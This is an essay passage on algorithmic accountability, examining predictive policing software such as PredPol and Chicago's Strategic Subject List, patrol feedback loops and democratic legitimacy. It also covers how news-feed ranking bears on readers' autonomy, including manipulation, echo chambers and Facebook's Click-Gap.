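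None of this requires a human to approve each decision. No official needs to look at an accurate speed camera's photographs, as long as the head of the city's transport department can explain where the cameras are and how often they misread number plates, and someone can show drivers the evidence against them. Human approval is also not enough to make someone accountable, since Dean's officer approved every rating but could not answer for any of them.

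The person named as responsible for a system also needs the power to obtain information from the supplier, audit the results and stop using the system. Without that power, she could become another crumple zone. Adensamer and colleagues worked with the Vienna Chamber of Labour on guidelines and a prototype digital tool, Vera. These help organisations work out who is responsible for what before they introduce such a system, and find tasks that nobody is responsible for. In Houston, an exercise like this would have shown that no one at the district could check a teacher's score.

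## Predictive policing and democratic legitimacy

A defendant with a high risk score can at least ask an official to explain it, but usually nobody is in a position to ask why police software picked out a street for extra patrols. The software has not scored any particular resident, and residents may not know that the police use it. If anyone holds the police accountable for using the software, it will probably have to be voters and the councils they elect.

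### Boxes and lists

Predictive policing uses statistics to decide where police should go or whom they should watch. The best-known tool for choosing places was PredPol, which grew out of work by the Los Angeles police and researchers at UCLA. It borrows a model of earthquakes, in which each one raises the chance of aftershocks nearby, because burglars often strike again soon in the same area. The software divides a city into boxes about 150 metres square and estimates a daily crime rate for each, using a formula from Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*:

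expected rate = background rate + the sum, over past crimes in the box, of θ × ω × e^(−ω × days since the crime)

The background rate depends on how much crime the box had over the past year. θ is the average number of further crimes that each crime sets off, and ω determines how quickly that effect fades. Suppose, using invented numbers, that θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1. A box with a background rate of 0.02 burglaries a day that had a burglary yesterday has a rate of 0.038, which ranks it above a box with a background rate of 0.03 and no recent burglaries. Ten days after the burglary, its rate has fallen to 0.027, and it ranks below the other box.

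In Los Angeles, commanders gave officers a map of the 20 highest-ranked boxes. Officers were supposed to spend their spare time in those boxes but could decide what to do there, so the map was decision support. The formula does not include residents' race or income.

Chicago's Strategic Subject List, launched in 2012, scored residents from 0 to 500 on how likely they were to be involved in violence, as either a shooter or a victim. By 2016, more than 280,000 people had scores high enough to attract police attention, according to *What Works in American Policing*, an overview by the R Street Institute, an American think tank. Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* recounts that Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old with no record of violence, learned he was on the list when an officer arrived unannounced and warned him not to commit further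 crimes.

The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, evaluated the first version of the list and found that it did not reduce gun violence. People on it were more likely to be arrested but no less likely to be shot. Police may have used the list to find suspects, or they might have arrested the same people without it. The city dropped the programme in 2019, after its inspector general criticised unreliable scores, poor training and consequences for people whose arrests had never led to a conviction.

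The R Street Institute contrasts the list with focused deterrence, in which officials warn the people at highest risk but also offer them social services. A review of two dozen evaluations found that most such programmes clearly reduced violence. The same forecast can therefore help or harm someone, depending on how officials use it.

### The feedback loop

Suppose two districts have equal crime, and a patrol in either one would find 10 offences a month. By chance, the police have 11 offences on record for the first district and 10 for the second. They send their only patrol to the district with the higher count and record only the crimes it finds. After a month the counts are 21 and 10. After a year they are 131 and 10. Every record is true, but the first district appears to have 13 times as much crime because the police patrolled only there.

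The feedback loop depends on how the police use the crime counts. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a force that chooses a district at random each day, with odds in proportion to each district's recorded crime. If the districts have equal crime, each one's share of patrols settles at a level that depends on early luck. When two such districts start with counts of 11 and 10, the first has about a two-in-three chance of ending up with between 42 and 63 per cent of patrols.

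When a force divides patrols between two districts in proportion to their recorded crime, a small difference between them can grow. If an officer has a 10 per cent chance of finding a crime on each visit to the first district and an 11 per cent chance in the second, the second eventually gets practically all the patrols. It would get only 52 per cent if patrols matched crime. Each visit there is slightly more likely to add a record, which makes the next visit there more likely too. This can happen very slowly. If the two districts start with equal counts, the second one's records have to grow about 2,000-fold before it gets twice as many patrols as the first. A force that always goes to the district with the higher count keeps returning to the same one from the start. PredPol is closer to this second rule, because it sends officers to the top 20 boxes.

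Victims' reports weaken the feedback loop because people report burglaries whether or not an officer is nearby. The table applies Ensign and colleagues' formula to the districts with rates of 10 and 11 per cent, and assumes that victims' reports reflect the same rates.

| Weight of victims' reports in the records | Patrols to the 10% district | Patrols to the 11% district |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 100% |
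| One-tenth | 38% | 62% |
| Half | 46% | 54% |
| All | 48% | 52% |

The loop is therefore a serious problem for drug possession and public drinking, which police mostly discover themselves, and a much smaller one for burglary and car theft. The risk is less clear for violent crime, since only 41 per cent of victims of violence in a 2019 federal report had told the police. If some neighbourhoods report less than others, the map will be wrong, but the error won't grow unless patrols also change how much people report. Ensign and colleagues show that a force can also prevent the runaway loop by changing which records it feeds into the software, without altering the software.

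*To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) simulated the feedback loop in predictive policing for drug crime in Oakland, California. Public health data suggested that rates of drug use were similar across the city. But arrests for possession were about 200 times as common in parts of West Oakland and along International Boulevard as elsewhere, according to the American Mathematical Society. When Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on police records, it selected mainly Black and Latino neighbourhoods. When they added the crimes that the simulated patrols discovered, the forecasts moved further from the estimated pattern of drug use.

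PredPol said in Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* that it did not forecast drug crime, because police can enforce drug laws selectively. Other critics objected that the software learns from crime reports, not arrests. Lum replied in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by HRDAG, the human rights research group where she worked, that she and Isaac had used a version of Oakland's crime reports. Her reply is fair, since a report of drug possession usually exists because an officer found the drugs. PredPol's point is stronger, because the simulation is good evidence against forecasting drug crime this way but doesn't show much about cities that forecast burglary.

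### What the trials found

Mohler and colleagues tested the software in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. The trial periods partly overlapped and totaled 510 test days across the divisions. Each day, the software and a human crime analyst separately chose the boxes, and a random draw decided which map officers would get. The officers did not know there were two kinds of map. Two of the researchers had founded PredPol, and three others sat on its board of advisers.

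The software was better than the analysts at choosing boxes. In a separate test in Kent, England, where officers never received the maps, its boxes covered about 0.1 per cent of the land. They contained 9.8 per cent of the relevant crimes in Maidstone, compared with 6.8 per cent for the analyst's boxes, and 6.8 per cent in Sevenoaks, compared with 4.0 per cent. In one Los Angeles division, the software's boxes contained 4.7 per cent and the analyst's 2.1 per cent.

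The evidence that the software reduced crime is weaker. Mohler and colleagues estimated a 7.4 per cent reduction by comparing crime with the time officers spent in the software's boxes. But officers visited the boxes when they were free, and they have less free time on days with more crime, so patrol time could fall as crime rose even if the patrols prevented no crime.

Because the map used each day was chosen at random, the crime counts can be compared directly. The Foothill division had 346 of the targeted crimes on its 62 days with the software's map and 347 on its 62 days with the analyst's. North Hollywood averaged 8.7 a day with the software and 8.9 with the analyst. Southwest had 981 with the software and 986 with the analyst, over 117 days each. The software could still have a small benefit, but a police chief has little reason here to expect that switching from an analyst to the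 software will cut crime. The trial also had no days without directed patrols, so it cannot show how much either map helped.

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) later analysed arrests from the same trial. It acknowledged that the estimates were too imprecise to conclude that the software had reduced crime more than the analysts had. It found no significant difference between the two conditions in the share of arrests by ethnic group. Officers made about twice as many arrests inside the boxes on the software's days, but those boxes also had more crime, and arrests per crime were no higher.

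This is some reassurance that the software did not make arrests more biased than the analysts' maps did. It doesn't show that either was fair, and the researchers could not count stops and searches that ended without an arrest. Brantingham and colleagues are optimistic only about forecasts based on reported crimes such as burglary. They think pessimism may be warranted if a department forecasts arrests, or offences that officers can choose to ignore.

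In a separate randomised trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, RAND tested a model that the police department had built itself and found no meaningful drop in property crime compared with similar areas.

Police in Plainfield, New Jersey, hardly used PredPol's forecasts, which made it possible to check the software's real-world accuracy. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) compared 23,631 forecasts from 2018 with crimes reported to the police, leaving out the few forecast areas that officers had visited. A forecast counted as correct if a crime of the predicted type happened in the area during a shift of nearly 12 hours. Fewer than 100 forecasts were correct, or less than half a per cent.

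That number makes the software look worse than it was. Plainfield had only 336 reported crimes of the relevant kinds in the whole period, so even if each had fallen in a different box, the success rate would have been only about 1.4 per cent. The share of those crimes that the forecasts correctly predicted is more informative, and it was 10 per cent, or 34 crimes. The Markup concluded that the software did slightly better than choosing locations at random. Results from one city can't show how well it worked elsewhere, but Plainfield got little for the $20,500 it paid for the first year.

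### The argument from legitimacy

Even an accurate forecast leaves open whether the police are entitled to act on it. Political legitimacy is the justification of a government's right to exercise power over those subject to it. Rubel and colleagues argue that forecasting software can interfere with the way citizens give police this justification:

1. The use of public power is justified by citizens' will, by being good policy that people have sound reason to believe is good, or by some combination of the two.
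2. Both kinds of justification depend on citizens being able to understand and judge what the government does.
3. Some uses of forecasting software prevent them from doing so.
4. Those uses therefore undermine the process that makes policing legitimate.

The first premise combines two traditions. Rawls and Pettit base legitimacy on what citizens could accept or control. On Pettit's view, people who lose a political decision in a legitimate system can regard the loss as tough luck, not as a sign that someone else is in charge. Joseph Raz bases legitimate authority on expertise. On his view, a government has authority over people if following its directions helps them do what they already have reason to do. Similarly, tourists on a wildlife trip should leave when their guide says the animals are becoming dangerous.

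Neither a majority vote nor expert judgment seems to be enough alone. A majority can vote for something cruel, and the evidence about most policies is too uncertain for experts to settle the matter. Rubel and colleagues adapt a combined view from the philosopher Fabienne Peter, on which a policy needs less democratic support as the evidence for it gets stronger. But someone has to decide how strong the evidence is, and if the police do, they are judging their own policy. Even a policy with strong evidence behind it therefore needs someone outside the department to check it.

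The second premise involves autonomy. A citizen who votes for a policy because officials lied to her about it has not really endorsed it. Even if a policy is good, the police cannot justify it by its merits if nobody has evidence of them.

The third premise is the most difficult part of the argument. Rubel and colleagues object that police used PredPol's forecasts for purposes the evidence did not cover, rather than making the more obvious complaint that the software was secret. They think there was some evidence that PredPol helped against property crime. In Santa Cruz, California, burglaries were 27 per cent lower in July 2011, when police were trying out the software, than in the previous July, though one month's figures cannot show that the software was the cause. But some officers stayed in the boxes where PredPol forecast crime to question people and run record checks, which slowed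 their response to emergencies. Los Angeles sent helicopters over the boxes. Courts may also treat a "high crime area" as one reason for allowing an officer to stop and frisk someone, even though a forecast that a car may be stolen from a street is no evidence against a person walking down it.

Citizens who heard that the software reduced burglary would therefore have judged a different policy from the one the police were carrying out. Rubel and colleagues do not conclude that PredPol was illegitimate overall. They regard legitimacy as a matter of degree, and voters might have supported these wider uses if they had known about them.

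Officers' discretion made this problem worse. Mohler and colleagues tested a method of choosing which boxes on a map to patrol, but left officers to decide what to do there, so the trial could not show that any particular tactic was justified. Requiring a human to make the final decision doesn't help the public judge a policy if that person can use the forecast however they like.

### What the public could not see

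Secrecy still matters, but secrecy about the formula matters less than people often assume. PredPol's founders published their formula, but the public usually could not find out which areas the software flagged, what officers did there, or whether crime went down.

In 2021 The Markup and Gizmodo found that the software disproportionately sent officers to low-income, Black and Latino neighbourhoods in 38 jurisdictions. They could examine the forecasts only because someone had left them on an unprotected server, linked from a page on the Los Angeles police website. Access was later restricted. Los Angeles residents learned basic facts about their police force's programmes only after years of litigation over public records, and Chicago refused to disclose the variables behind its scores.

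Public information could also be wrong. PredPol's website quoted a Plainfield sergeant who said he had trained more than 100 officers to patrol its boxes. Yet *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (The Markup, 2023) reports that officials said the department had never used the software to direct patrols. A resident who relied on the website would have misjudged both what the police were doing and how well it worked.

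These facts differ from those a defendant needs to challenge his own score. To judge a patrol policy, a resident needs to know about the streets as a whole, including those where she doesn't live, but she doesn't need to know the value of θ. Rubel and colleagues similarly argue that how a criminal justice system uses its power is everyone's legitimate concern, whether or not a particular person has a claim to an explanation.

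### Discretion and elected councils

A defender of the software can reply that ordinary police discretion is no easier to inspect. New York's officers made millions of street stops on their own judgement, without forecasting software. The analysts' choices in the Los Angeles and Kent trials were also hard to explain. Simple counts of recent crime matched only 13 to 40 per cent of the boxes they chose, and the researchers could only suggest explanations for the rest, such as tips about local offenders or the difficulty of keeping 20 places in mind. Between 8 and 19 per cent of the analysts' boxes had no crime throughout the experiment.

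An elected council can approve a predictive policing tool, set conditions for it and cancel it, but it cannot vote on each officer's hunches. This is a good reply to anyone who wants to abolish the software and leave everything to officers' judgement. A tool also leaves records, so a simple audit in Plainfield would have shown that officers had visited only 129 of the 23,760 boxes, probably by coincidence.

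The reply is weaker if the council does not get those records. Suppose a council approves forecasts for burglary patrols after reading about the Los Angeles trial. Two years later, officers are using the forecast boxes to decide whom to search. The council approved the contract but never considered the searches. Its vote could justify them only if it knew what officers did in the boxes and could stop it. A sensible approval would therefore cover one use for a limited time, require the police to publish where the boxes fall and what happens there, and pay for an independent comparison with similar districts.

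A well-informed vote can still be unfair. If nearly all the boxes fall in neighbourhoods with a tenth of the city's voters, the other nine-tenths may approve searches they will never experience. Rubel and colleagues accept that democratic approval cannot justify a sufficiently harmful policy. Their test of reasonable endorsement helps explain why, since people in those neighbourhoods may have good reason to reject the policy no matter how many others vote for it.

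Elections did not prevent abuse in Pasco County, Florida, where voters choose the sheriff. From 2011 the sheriff's office used an algorithm to identify likely future offenders, including children, and repeatedly sent deputies to their homes, often at night. Former deputies said their leaders wanted them to pressure people until they moved away or sued. In a 2024 settlement, the office admitted violating residents' constitutional rights, paid four of them $105,000 and agreed never to run such a programme again. People need courts as well as elections to protect them from policies like this.

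An officer's judgement and a forecast both need public control, and the forecast may be easier to control if its results are public. The argument from legitimacy is therefore not a reason to prefer the officer's judgement.

### After PredPol

PredPol lost its best-known customers before it closed. Los Angeles dropped it in 2020, after the police department's inspector general found too little data to tell whether it reduced crime. Santa Cruz, where the company was founded, banned predictive policing the same year. The company renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and planned to shut down at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, the maker of the gunshot detection system ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers and moved Geolitica's customers to its own patrol software. SoundThinking said it had not bought the crime-prediction code.

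Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned some systems that forecast a person's criminal behaviour by profiling them. The ban applies more to lists of people than to maps of places, because a forecast about a street does not profile any individual. In the United States, some members of Congress asked the Department of Justice in 2024 to stop funding predictive policing until police forces could show that they would not use it in discriminatory ways.

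The R Street Institute reports that standalone prediction products have largely disappeared, but that companies now sell forecasts in packages with cameras, facial recognition and real-time data. It recommends that police adopt such tools cautiously, after independent testing. With these packages, a council may approve a patrol-management contract without noticing that it includes forecasting. Geolitica's 2022 offer to San Ramon, California, did list the parts separately. Only the most expensive of its three options included automated patrol guidance, and the police department bought the cheapest.

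## News feeds and the autonomy of readers

Feed ranking directs readers' attention to particular posts, much as police forecasts direct officers' attention to particular streets. The complaint is that feeds shape what people notice, believe and want, and so interfere with their capacity to form their own values. Unlike risk scores in sentencing, the ranking does not judge the reader or affect whether she goes to prison. Accuracy is a weak defence, because a feed that predicts perfectly what a reader will respond to could be worse for her than one that often guesses wrong.

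### How a feed orders posts

Companies' systems differ in detail, but ranking usually takes four steps. The software gathers the posts a user could see, such as those from friends and pages she follows. It predicts how likely she is to click on or reply to each post, and how long she will spend on it. It multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results for each post. Then it sorts the posts by their totals.

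The table ranks three posts for one reader, using invented predictions. The viewing weights give one point each for a click, a reply and a minute of viewing. The reply weights give one point for a click, 20 for a reply and 0.2 for each minute of viewing.

| Post | Chance of a click | Chance of a reply | Expected minutes | Score with viewing weights | Score with reply weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
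| Cousin's wedding photo | 30% | 6% | 0.3 | 0.66 (third) | 1.56 (second) |
| Video report on flood defences | 20% | 1% | 2.0 | 2.21 (first) | 0.80 (third) |
| Angry post about the mayor | 25% | 12% | 0.6 | 0.97 (second) | 2.77 (first) |

The same predictions can put the flood report first or last, depending on which set of weights the company uses. Someone at the company has to decide whether a reply is worth one minute of viewing or a hundred. This is an editorial choice, like choosing a newspaper's front page, but no editor sees the feed that this reader gets.

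Facebook has changed which posts its news feed favours. *Click‑Gap, paternalism, and tech giants’ relationships with their users* (Donohue, 2023) reports that the company at one point prioritised the time people spent on the site, which favoured professionally produced videos. A 2018 update, supposedly meant to encourage interaction, favoured posts from friends and family, but also viral memes and divisive content. The company also has to decide how to measure things like how "close" two users are.

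What a platform's recommendations favour can affect what people produce, as happened on YouTube. Rubel, Castro and Pham recount in *Ensuring the Conditions of Agency* (2021) that YouTube first recommended videos to get as many clicks as possible, which rewarded misleading titles. In 2012 it switched to favouring watch time. Watch time grew by 50 per cent a year until 2015, but the change also helped conspiracy theorists, whose videos hold people's attention.

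Showing the newest posts first would avoid the predictions but would still be a choice, since it favours people who post often. Donohue denies that any particular order is the moral default. Habgood-Coote argues more broadly, in *Towards a Critical Social Epistemology of Social Media*, that no system for spreading knowledge is neutral, because its goals, such as accurate beliefs and a fair hearing for everyone, can conflict.

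### Persuasion, nudges and manipulation

Influencing people is not wrong in itself. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) distinguishes manipulation from persuasion and coercion. Persuading someone means giving her reasons she can assess, while coercing her means limiting her options until only one is rational. In both cases she usually knows what is happening. The paper defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. Lying is one way to do this, but a manipulator can also play on her fears or on common biases without saying anything false.

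A nudge is a change in the setting of a choice that is meant to influence the result. Susser and colleagues think only some nudges are manipulative. A nutrition label gives a customer information she can think about. Putting the salad at eye level in a cafeteria plausibly manipulates her, because it works through a bias she doesn't notice. That nudge might still be justified, but in their view even manipulation for someone's own good does some harm, because she no longer understands why she acts as she does.

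Some uses of social media would clearly fit this definition. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on internal Facebook documents about the company's alleged ability to detect when teenagers felt insecure. Facebook said it had never used this information to target advertisements. A company that timed its advertisements for moments when a teenager felt worthless would be exploiting a weakness that she did not know it could see.

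Ordinary feed ranking is a harder case. Most users probably know that the company chooses the order, but they can't easily find out why a particular post came first. It is also unclear whether anyone intends to exploit a weakness. An engineer who gives replies a high weight may only want people to talk to each other, but the software may favour angry posts because they get replies. Once the company's staff know this and keep the weight anyway, they will find it much harder to deny that they are exploiting people's anger.

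Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, object that showing manipulation would not show a loss of autonomy. They imagine an app, Breakthrough, that helps people free themselves from social expectations. It reminds a user called Cordula of her goals and prompts her to question her motives. She drops several old friends, starts training for a triathlon and, after reflection, fully endorses this life. Klenk and Hancock think that she is autonomous, but that the app influences her so strongly that it seems to manipulate her.

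The example doesn't quite refute Susser and colleagues. Cordula knows what the app is for, and it works by getting her to reflect, so on their definition it probably doesn't manipulate her. The example only works for someone who thinks influence can be manipulative without being hidden. But Klenk and Hancock are right to conclude that researchers need evidence about what feeds do to people. Calling a feed manipulative doesn't show how much it has changed a reader's beliefs or whether the reader would object to the change.

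### Epistemic bubbles and echo chambers

Feeds may also affect people by leaving things out. Nguyen's *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* distinguishes two structures that people often confuse. In an epistemic bubble, people don't hear some relevant voices, perhaps by accident. In an echo chamber, other members have taught them to distrust those voices. New evidence can burst a bubble, but it may strengthen an echo chamber, because its members expect outsiders to disagree and take the disagreement as proof that they are dishonest or ignorant.

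*Epistemic Paternalism Online* (Castro, Pham and Rubel 2020) gives an example that looks like a bubble. In 2019 a woman in Michigan went to a meeting held by her congressman, the only Republican representative then calling for President Trump's impeachment. She told a reporter she was surprised to hear that the Mueller report on Russian interference in the 2016 election contained anything negative about the president. The report had been public for more than a month. She learned this only because she happened to live in his district, but she did learn it once someone she was willing to listen to told her.

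The Reddit forum r/incels, for men who could not find partners, was an echo chamber. Its members encouraged violence against women, and its moderators banned people who disagreed. Reddit closed it in 2017. Rubel and colleagues think the company could have acted earlier, for instance by linking the forum to opposing views or letting people appeal bans. They accept that many members would have ignored the links. Appeals would probably do more, since they would limit the moderators' power to keep critics out.

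Feed ranking could easily create a bubble, because readers are unlikely to see a post that is always at the bottom. An echo chamber also requires people who teach others whom to distrust. Ranking can lead a lonely man to such people, but it doesn't fully explain what happens to him in the echo chamber.

Separate spaces for discussion can also be useful. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein worries that personalised news breaks up the shared discussion that democracy needs. Habgood-Coote counters with the philosopher Nancy Fraser's argument that in an unequal society, a single shared forum can make things worse for people who already struggle to be heard there. They may need places of their own to work out what they want to say. A support group for women who have suffered harassment might reasonably exclude men. It becomes an echo chamber only if it teaches its members that nobody outside can be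 trusted.

### Do feeds impair self-government?

Susser and colleagues and Rubel and colleagues make related arguments that software can undermine autonomy. Applied to feeds, the argument goes roughly as follows:

1. People govern themselves only if they could endorse their beliefs and desires after reflecting on them and on how they came to have them.
2. Feeds that rank posts by predicted engagement change what people believe and want.
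3. They often do this by bypassing people's reasoning or exploiting its limits.
4. People have no real alternative to these feeds.
5. Such feeds therefore make people less autonomous.

The first premise comes from the account of autonomy behind the reasonable endorsement test. The others are partly factual.

#### Changing beliefs

For a week in 2012, Facebook ran an experiment on 689,003 users without telling them. It filtered out some posts with positive emotional content for one group and some with negative content for another. The researchers, including Hancock, concluded that users can pass emotions to each other without being aware of it. This is evidence that changing a feed can affect people. But an experiment with so many participants can detect a very small effect, and evidence that people's moods changed doesn't show that their beliefs did.

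The evidence about content is more direct. Castro and colleagues cite experiments in which reading criticism of vaccines online strengthened people's anti-vaccine beliefs, because they didn't consider how credible the source was. The experiments show that posts can change beliefs, but not how much of the change is due to ranking. Suppose that 100 people see a false post about vaccines in a ranked feed and five of them come to believe it. If 80 of the 100 would have seen the post anyway in a feed that showed the newest posts first, the ranking accounts for only about one of the five new believers.

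Evidence about software recommendations has a similar gap. *The Guardian* examined 1,000 of YouTube's top recommendations around the 2016 US election. Rubel and colleagues report that when YouTube recommended a video favouring one of the two candidates, there was an 85 per cent chance that it favoured Trump rather than Clinton. Several conspiracy theorists told the newspaper that most of their traffic came from recommendations. The figures show that YouTube helped these videos find an audience, but not how many viewers changed their minds, since Trump's supporters may simply have watched more videos.

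Comparing users with different feeds could underestimate the effect of ranking. If a company changes the feeds of a few thousand people for a month, publishers have little reason to change what they produce. But when YouTube changed its recommendations for everyone, it changed which videos were worth making. Even someone who never used the recommendations could then have different videos to choose from.

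#### Bypassing reasoning

Rubel and colleagues describe the writer Nir Eyal's method for keeping people engaged. A notification gets the user's attention, and she opens the app because she expects a reward. The reward varies unpredictably, as it does with a slot machine, so she keeps checking. Finally she puts something into the app, such as time or a collection of badges, which makes it harder to leave. Someone who checks her phone for the fortieth time that day may have no reason for doing so that she would accept on reflection.

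However, an emotional response can be reasonable. If the mayor has taken bribes, a reader has good reason to be angry and to read more. Susser and colleagues allow for this by counting emotions as part of deliberation. They also require only that people be able in principle to endorse their reasons, not that they reflect on every choice.

Engagement doesn't measure whether readers are glad of how they spent their time. A reader might open the app to see her cousin's wedding photo and spend forty minutes arguing about the mayor. She might be glad she defended her view, or she might regret the argument, as she does every evening. The software records forty minutes and several replies in either case. If it learns only from her behaviour, it will give her more of the same, even if she would prefer to stop. This seems to be the most convincing part of the argument about autonomy, but it applies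 only to people who would rather not have the habit.

Getting people to reason more is also difficult. Before the 2020 US election, Twitter changed its repost button to open a comment box first, hoping that users would share posts more thoughtfully. The extra step gave users time to think but no added reason to do so. According to figures from Twitter that Habgood-Coote quotes, 45 per cent of the additional comments were a single word, and 70 per cent had fewer than 25 characters. Twitter reversed the change in December.

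#### Leaving no alternative

Rubel and colleagues doubt that users' agreement to all this means much, though a company can cite it in reply. In one study, only one or two of every 1,000 people shopping for software opened the contract, and most of those read little of it. In 2014 Europol offered free Wi-Fi on the condition that users hand over their first-born child, and six people accepted.

Users can still unfollow people, block them or close their accounts. Donohue points out that users can lose a lot by leaving, because Facebook may be the only practical way to keep in touch with some relatives or reach certain businesses. About seven in ten American adults said they used Facebook in 2021. How much users would lose varies widely, though. A teenager with several other apps can leave more easily than a shopkeeper who finds most of her customers on Facebook.

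The premise also concerns feeds that rank by engagement, and a company could provide the same connections with a different feed. In 2022 Meta, which owns Facebook, began to offer users more than one feed. An alternative like this weakens the fourth premise, as long as people can find it and don't have to choose it again each time.

The argument is therefore strongest against a company that knows many users regret how they spend their time on its site, still ranks posts by engagement, and makes other feeds hard to use. It applies even if users haven't come to believe anything false, but it doesn't show that feeds make everyone less autonomous.

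Facebook's experiment on emotions may have been wrong for a different reason. Castro and colleagues argue that the company used people without giving them a chance to consent. They reject the defence that companies test different versions of their sites all the time. In an ordinary test, the company might adopt any of the versions, but Facebook gave users deliberately defective versions out of curiosity. It could have asked for volunteers instead.

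Facebook always leaves out most of what a user could see, so it isn't obvious what makes one of these feeds defective. The better complaint is that users could reasonably expect the company to select posts for them, but not to do so in order to find out whether it could make them sadder.

### The dispute over Click-Gap

In April 2019 Facebook announced a measure called Click-Gap, which would lower the rank of links to websites that got a disproportionate share of their visitors from Facebook. If a site gets 900,000 clicks from Facebook and 10,000 from everywhere else, this may mean that its owners are good at exploiting the ranking and that few people seek it out. A well-known newspaper usually has many readers who come to it directly. Click-Gap doesn't check whether an article is true, so it may also push down an honest local paper that finds its readers through Facebook.

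Castro and colleagues, and later Rubel and colleagues in their book, defend Click-Gap as justified epistemic paternalism. They define epistemic paternalism as doing something regardless of what another person wants, just because one thinks it might improve what that person knows or believes. It need not restrict anyone's freedom. They adapt an example from the philosopher Shane Ryan, in which a mother buys her son a smoke alarm because she knows he would refuse if she asked first but expects him to accept it once she has bought it. She is being paternalistic even though her son remains free. Facebook likewise said it wanted to make people better informed, and it did not let users turn Click-Gap off.

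The defenders of Click-Gap then ask whether anyone could reasonably object to it. Users can still post what they like and follow whom they like. Most people want their beliefs to be accurate, so a user who avoids a false belief because of Click-Gap loses nothing she would endorse after reflection. People determined to reject vaccines are unlikely to change their minds because of such a mild measure. Publishers of false news lose some of their audience, but they can still promote their ideas in other ways. The defenders weigh this loss against the harm to people who catch diseases because others refuse vaccines.

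They also cite evidence that such policies work. After Facebook banned advertisements for fake news in 2016, users shared about 75 per cent less of it. This is encouraging, but the ban stopped people from paying to spread fake news, whereas Click-Gap lowers the rank of ordinary posts. The figure also measures how much fake news people shared, not whether they believed it.

#### Donohue's reply

Donohue supports Click-Gap but denies that it is paternalistic. She imagines an ethics committee at a company like Meta that wants to avoid paternalism. On the definition above, the committee could recommend adopting the same policy to make money, without caring whether users were better informed, but that would be terrible advice. The definition also probably doesn't fit the real case, because Meta is unlikely to have acted only to improve what people knew.

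Rubel and colleagues could answer that they never told companies to avoid paternalism. They think companies should practise it regularly, as long as it respects people's autonomy. Donohue replies that if being paternalistic makes no difference to whether a policy is right, there was little point in finding out whether Click-Gap was paternalistic. Donohue also argues that paternalism, if it is ever justified, requires the right kind of relationship. Parents have that relationship with their children because they are supposed to look after them, but Meta is not its users' guardian.

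In her view, paternalism worries us because someone takes a decision that belongs to somebody else. A mother may insist that her son wear a coat in freezing weather, but normally she shouldn't insist on the colour, even if she cares about his welfare in both cases, because the colour is up to him.

Donohue thinks the order of a Facebook feed belongs partly to Meta, partly to its users and partly to society. She gives three reasons, which she calls tentative: Facebook is so large that it affects what a whole society thinks, it benefits from people's dependence on it, and users helped to build it and then had to accept a series of changes. Users can therefore complain about their lack of a say in how the feed works, but not about Click-Gap in particular.

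This is a better account of what is at stake. Rubel and colleagues' own view of freedom supports it, because that view includes Pettit's condition that nobody has arbitrary power over a person. They conclude that Click-Gap doesn't dominate users, which is plausible if one looks only at what the measure does, but Meta could introduce, strengthen or drop it without anyone's permission. A company may have too much power to impose policies even if everyone could reasonably endorse the policy it chooses.

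Click-Gap also raises the problem of hidden influence. Facebook announced the policy, but users cannot tell which posts it has moved, so it resembles the salad at eye level. In its favour, it may correct a weakness in readers instead of exploiting one. If people tend to trust whatever is at the top of the feed, Click-Gap makes it harder for publishers to take advantage of them by gaming the ranking. A visible label would respect readers more, but someone would have to judge each site, and many readers might ignore the label.

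### Who should control a feed

No person can approve every post in every feed, so human control here has to mean control over the rules for ranking. That control could belong to the user, an editor or the public.

A user has control if she can choose between feeds or set the weights herself. The reader in the table could reduce the weight on replies and get the flood report back. This kind of control fits the autonomy argument best, because it lets her act on the preferences she has on reflection, not only those her clicks reveal. Limits on data collection would also help her. Susser and colleagues want stricter rules on what companies may collect, because a company that knows less about a user's fears is less able to exploit them.

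Letting users control their own feeds doesn't protect other people from the effects of their choices. Donohue is sceptical of a strict right to opt out of measures like Click-Gap, because opting out could defeat their purpose. If the people most attracted to false claims about vaccines turn the measure off, they will go on sharing those claims with everyone else, which can harm people who never chose a feed, such as a child who catches measles as a result.

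Habgood-Coote uses a model of group decisions from the philosopher Kevin Zollman to show how a feature can benefit each user but harm the group. Suppose 101 people vote on whether a claim is true, and each has separate evidence that is right 60 per cent of the time. If they vote without seeing each other's votes, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If they instead vote one after another and can see the earlier votes, the majority will be right only about 69 per cent of the time. This is because, if the first two agree, it's rational for everyone after them to follow, even those whose own evidence points the other way. If the first two disagree, the process starts again with the next pair.

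Yet nearly everyone has a reason to look at the earlier votes, because seeing them raises a reader's chance of being right from 60 to about 69 per cent. Real users are not so rational, and few questions have a simple yes-or-no answer, but many feeds show how many people liked a post before the reader has made up her mind. Each user might sensibly keep these counts switched on, although the group would learn more if everyone switched them off.

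An editor could take such effects into account, as company employees already do when they set weights. Castro and colleagues think it is reasonable to expect these employees to use discretion against misleading content. Unlike the software, an editor can explain why she prefers flood reports to arguments about the mayor. But she works for a company that sells advertising and can show more of it when readers spend longer on the site. Readers also can't vote her out, and they may not be able to switch to another site if most of their friends use this one.

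Donohue raises the possibility of public control, which would give some of these decisions to elected officials or regulators, but she does not settle what form it should take. She also asks which public should decide, since Facebook has users in many countries. A government that could set the weights directly might rank posts that criticise it lower. Even an honest majority might vote for a single shared feed that left no room for the separate spaces Fraser defends.

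These dangers are greatest if officials choose which views to promote. A regulator could instead require a company to publish its ranking weights, test how changes affect people and offer a usable alternative. Voters would then know whether a reply counts for as much as one minute of viewing or a hundred, and could object without asking the government to choose which posts people see.

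## The case for giving algorithms more say

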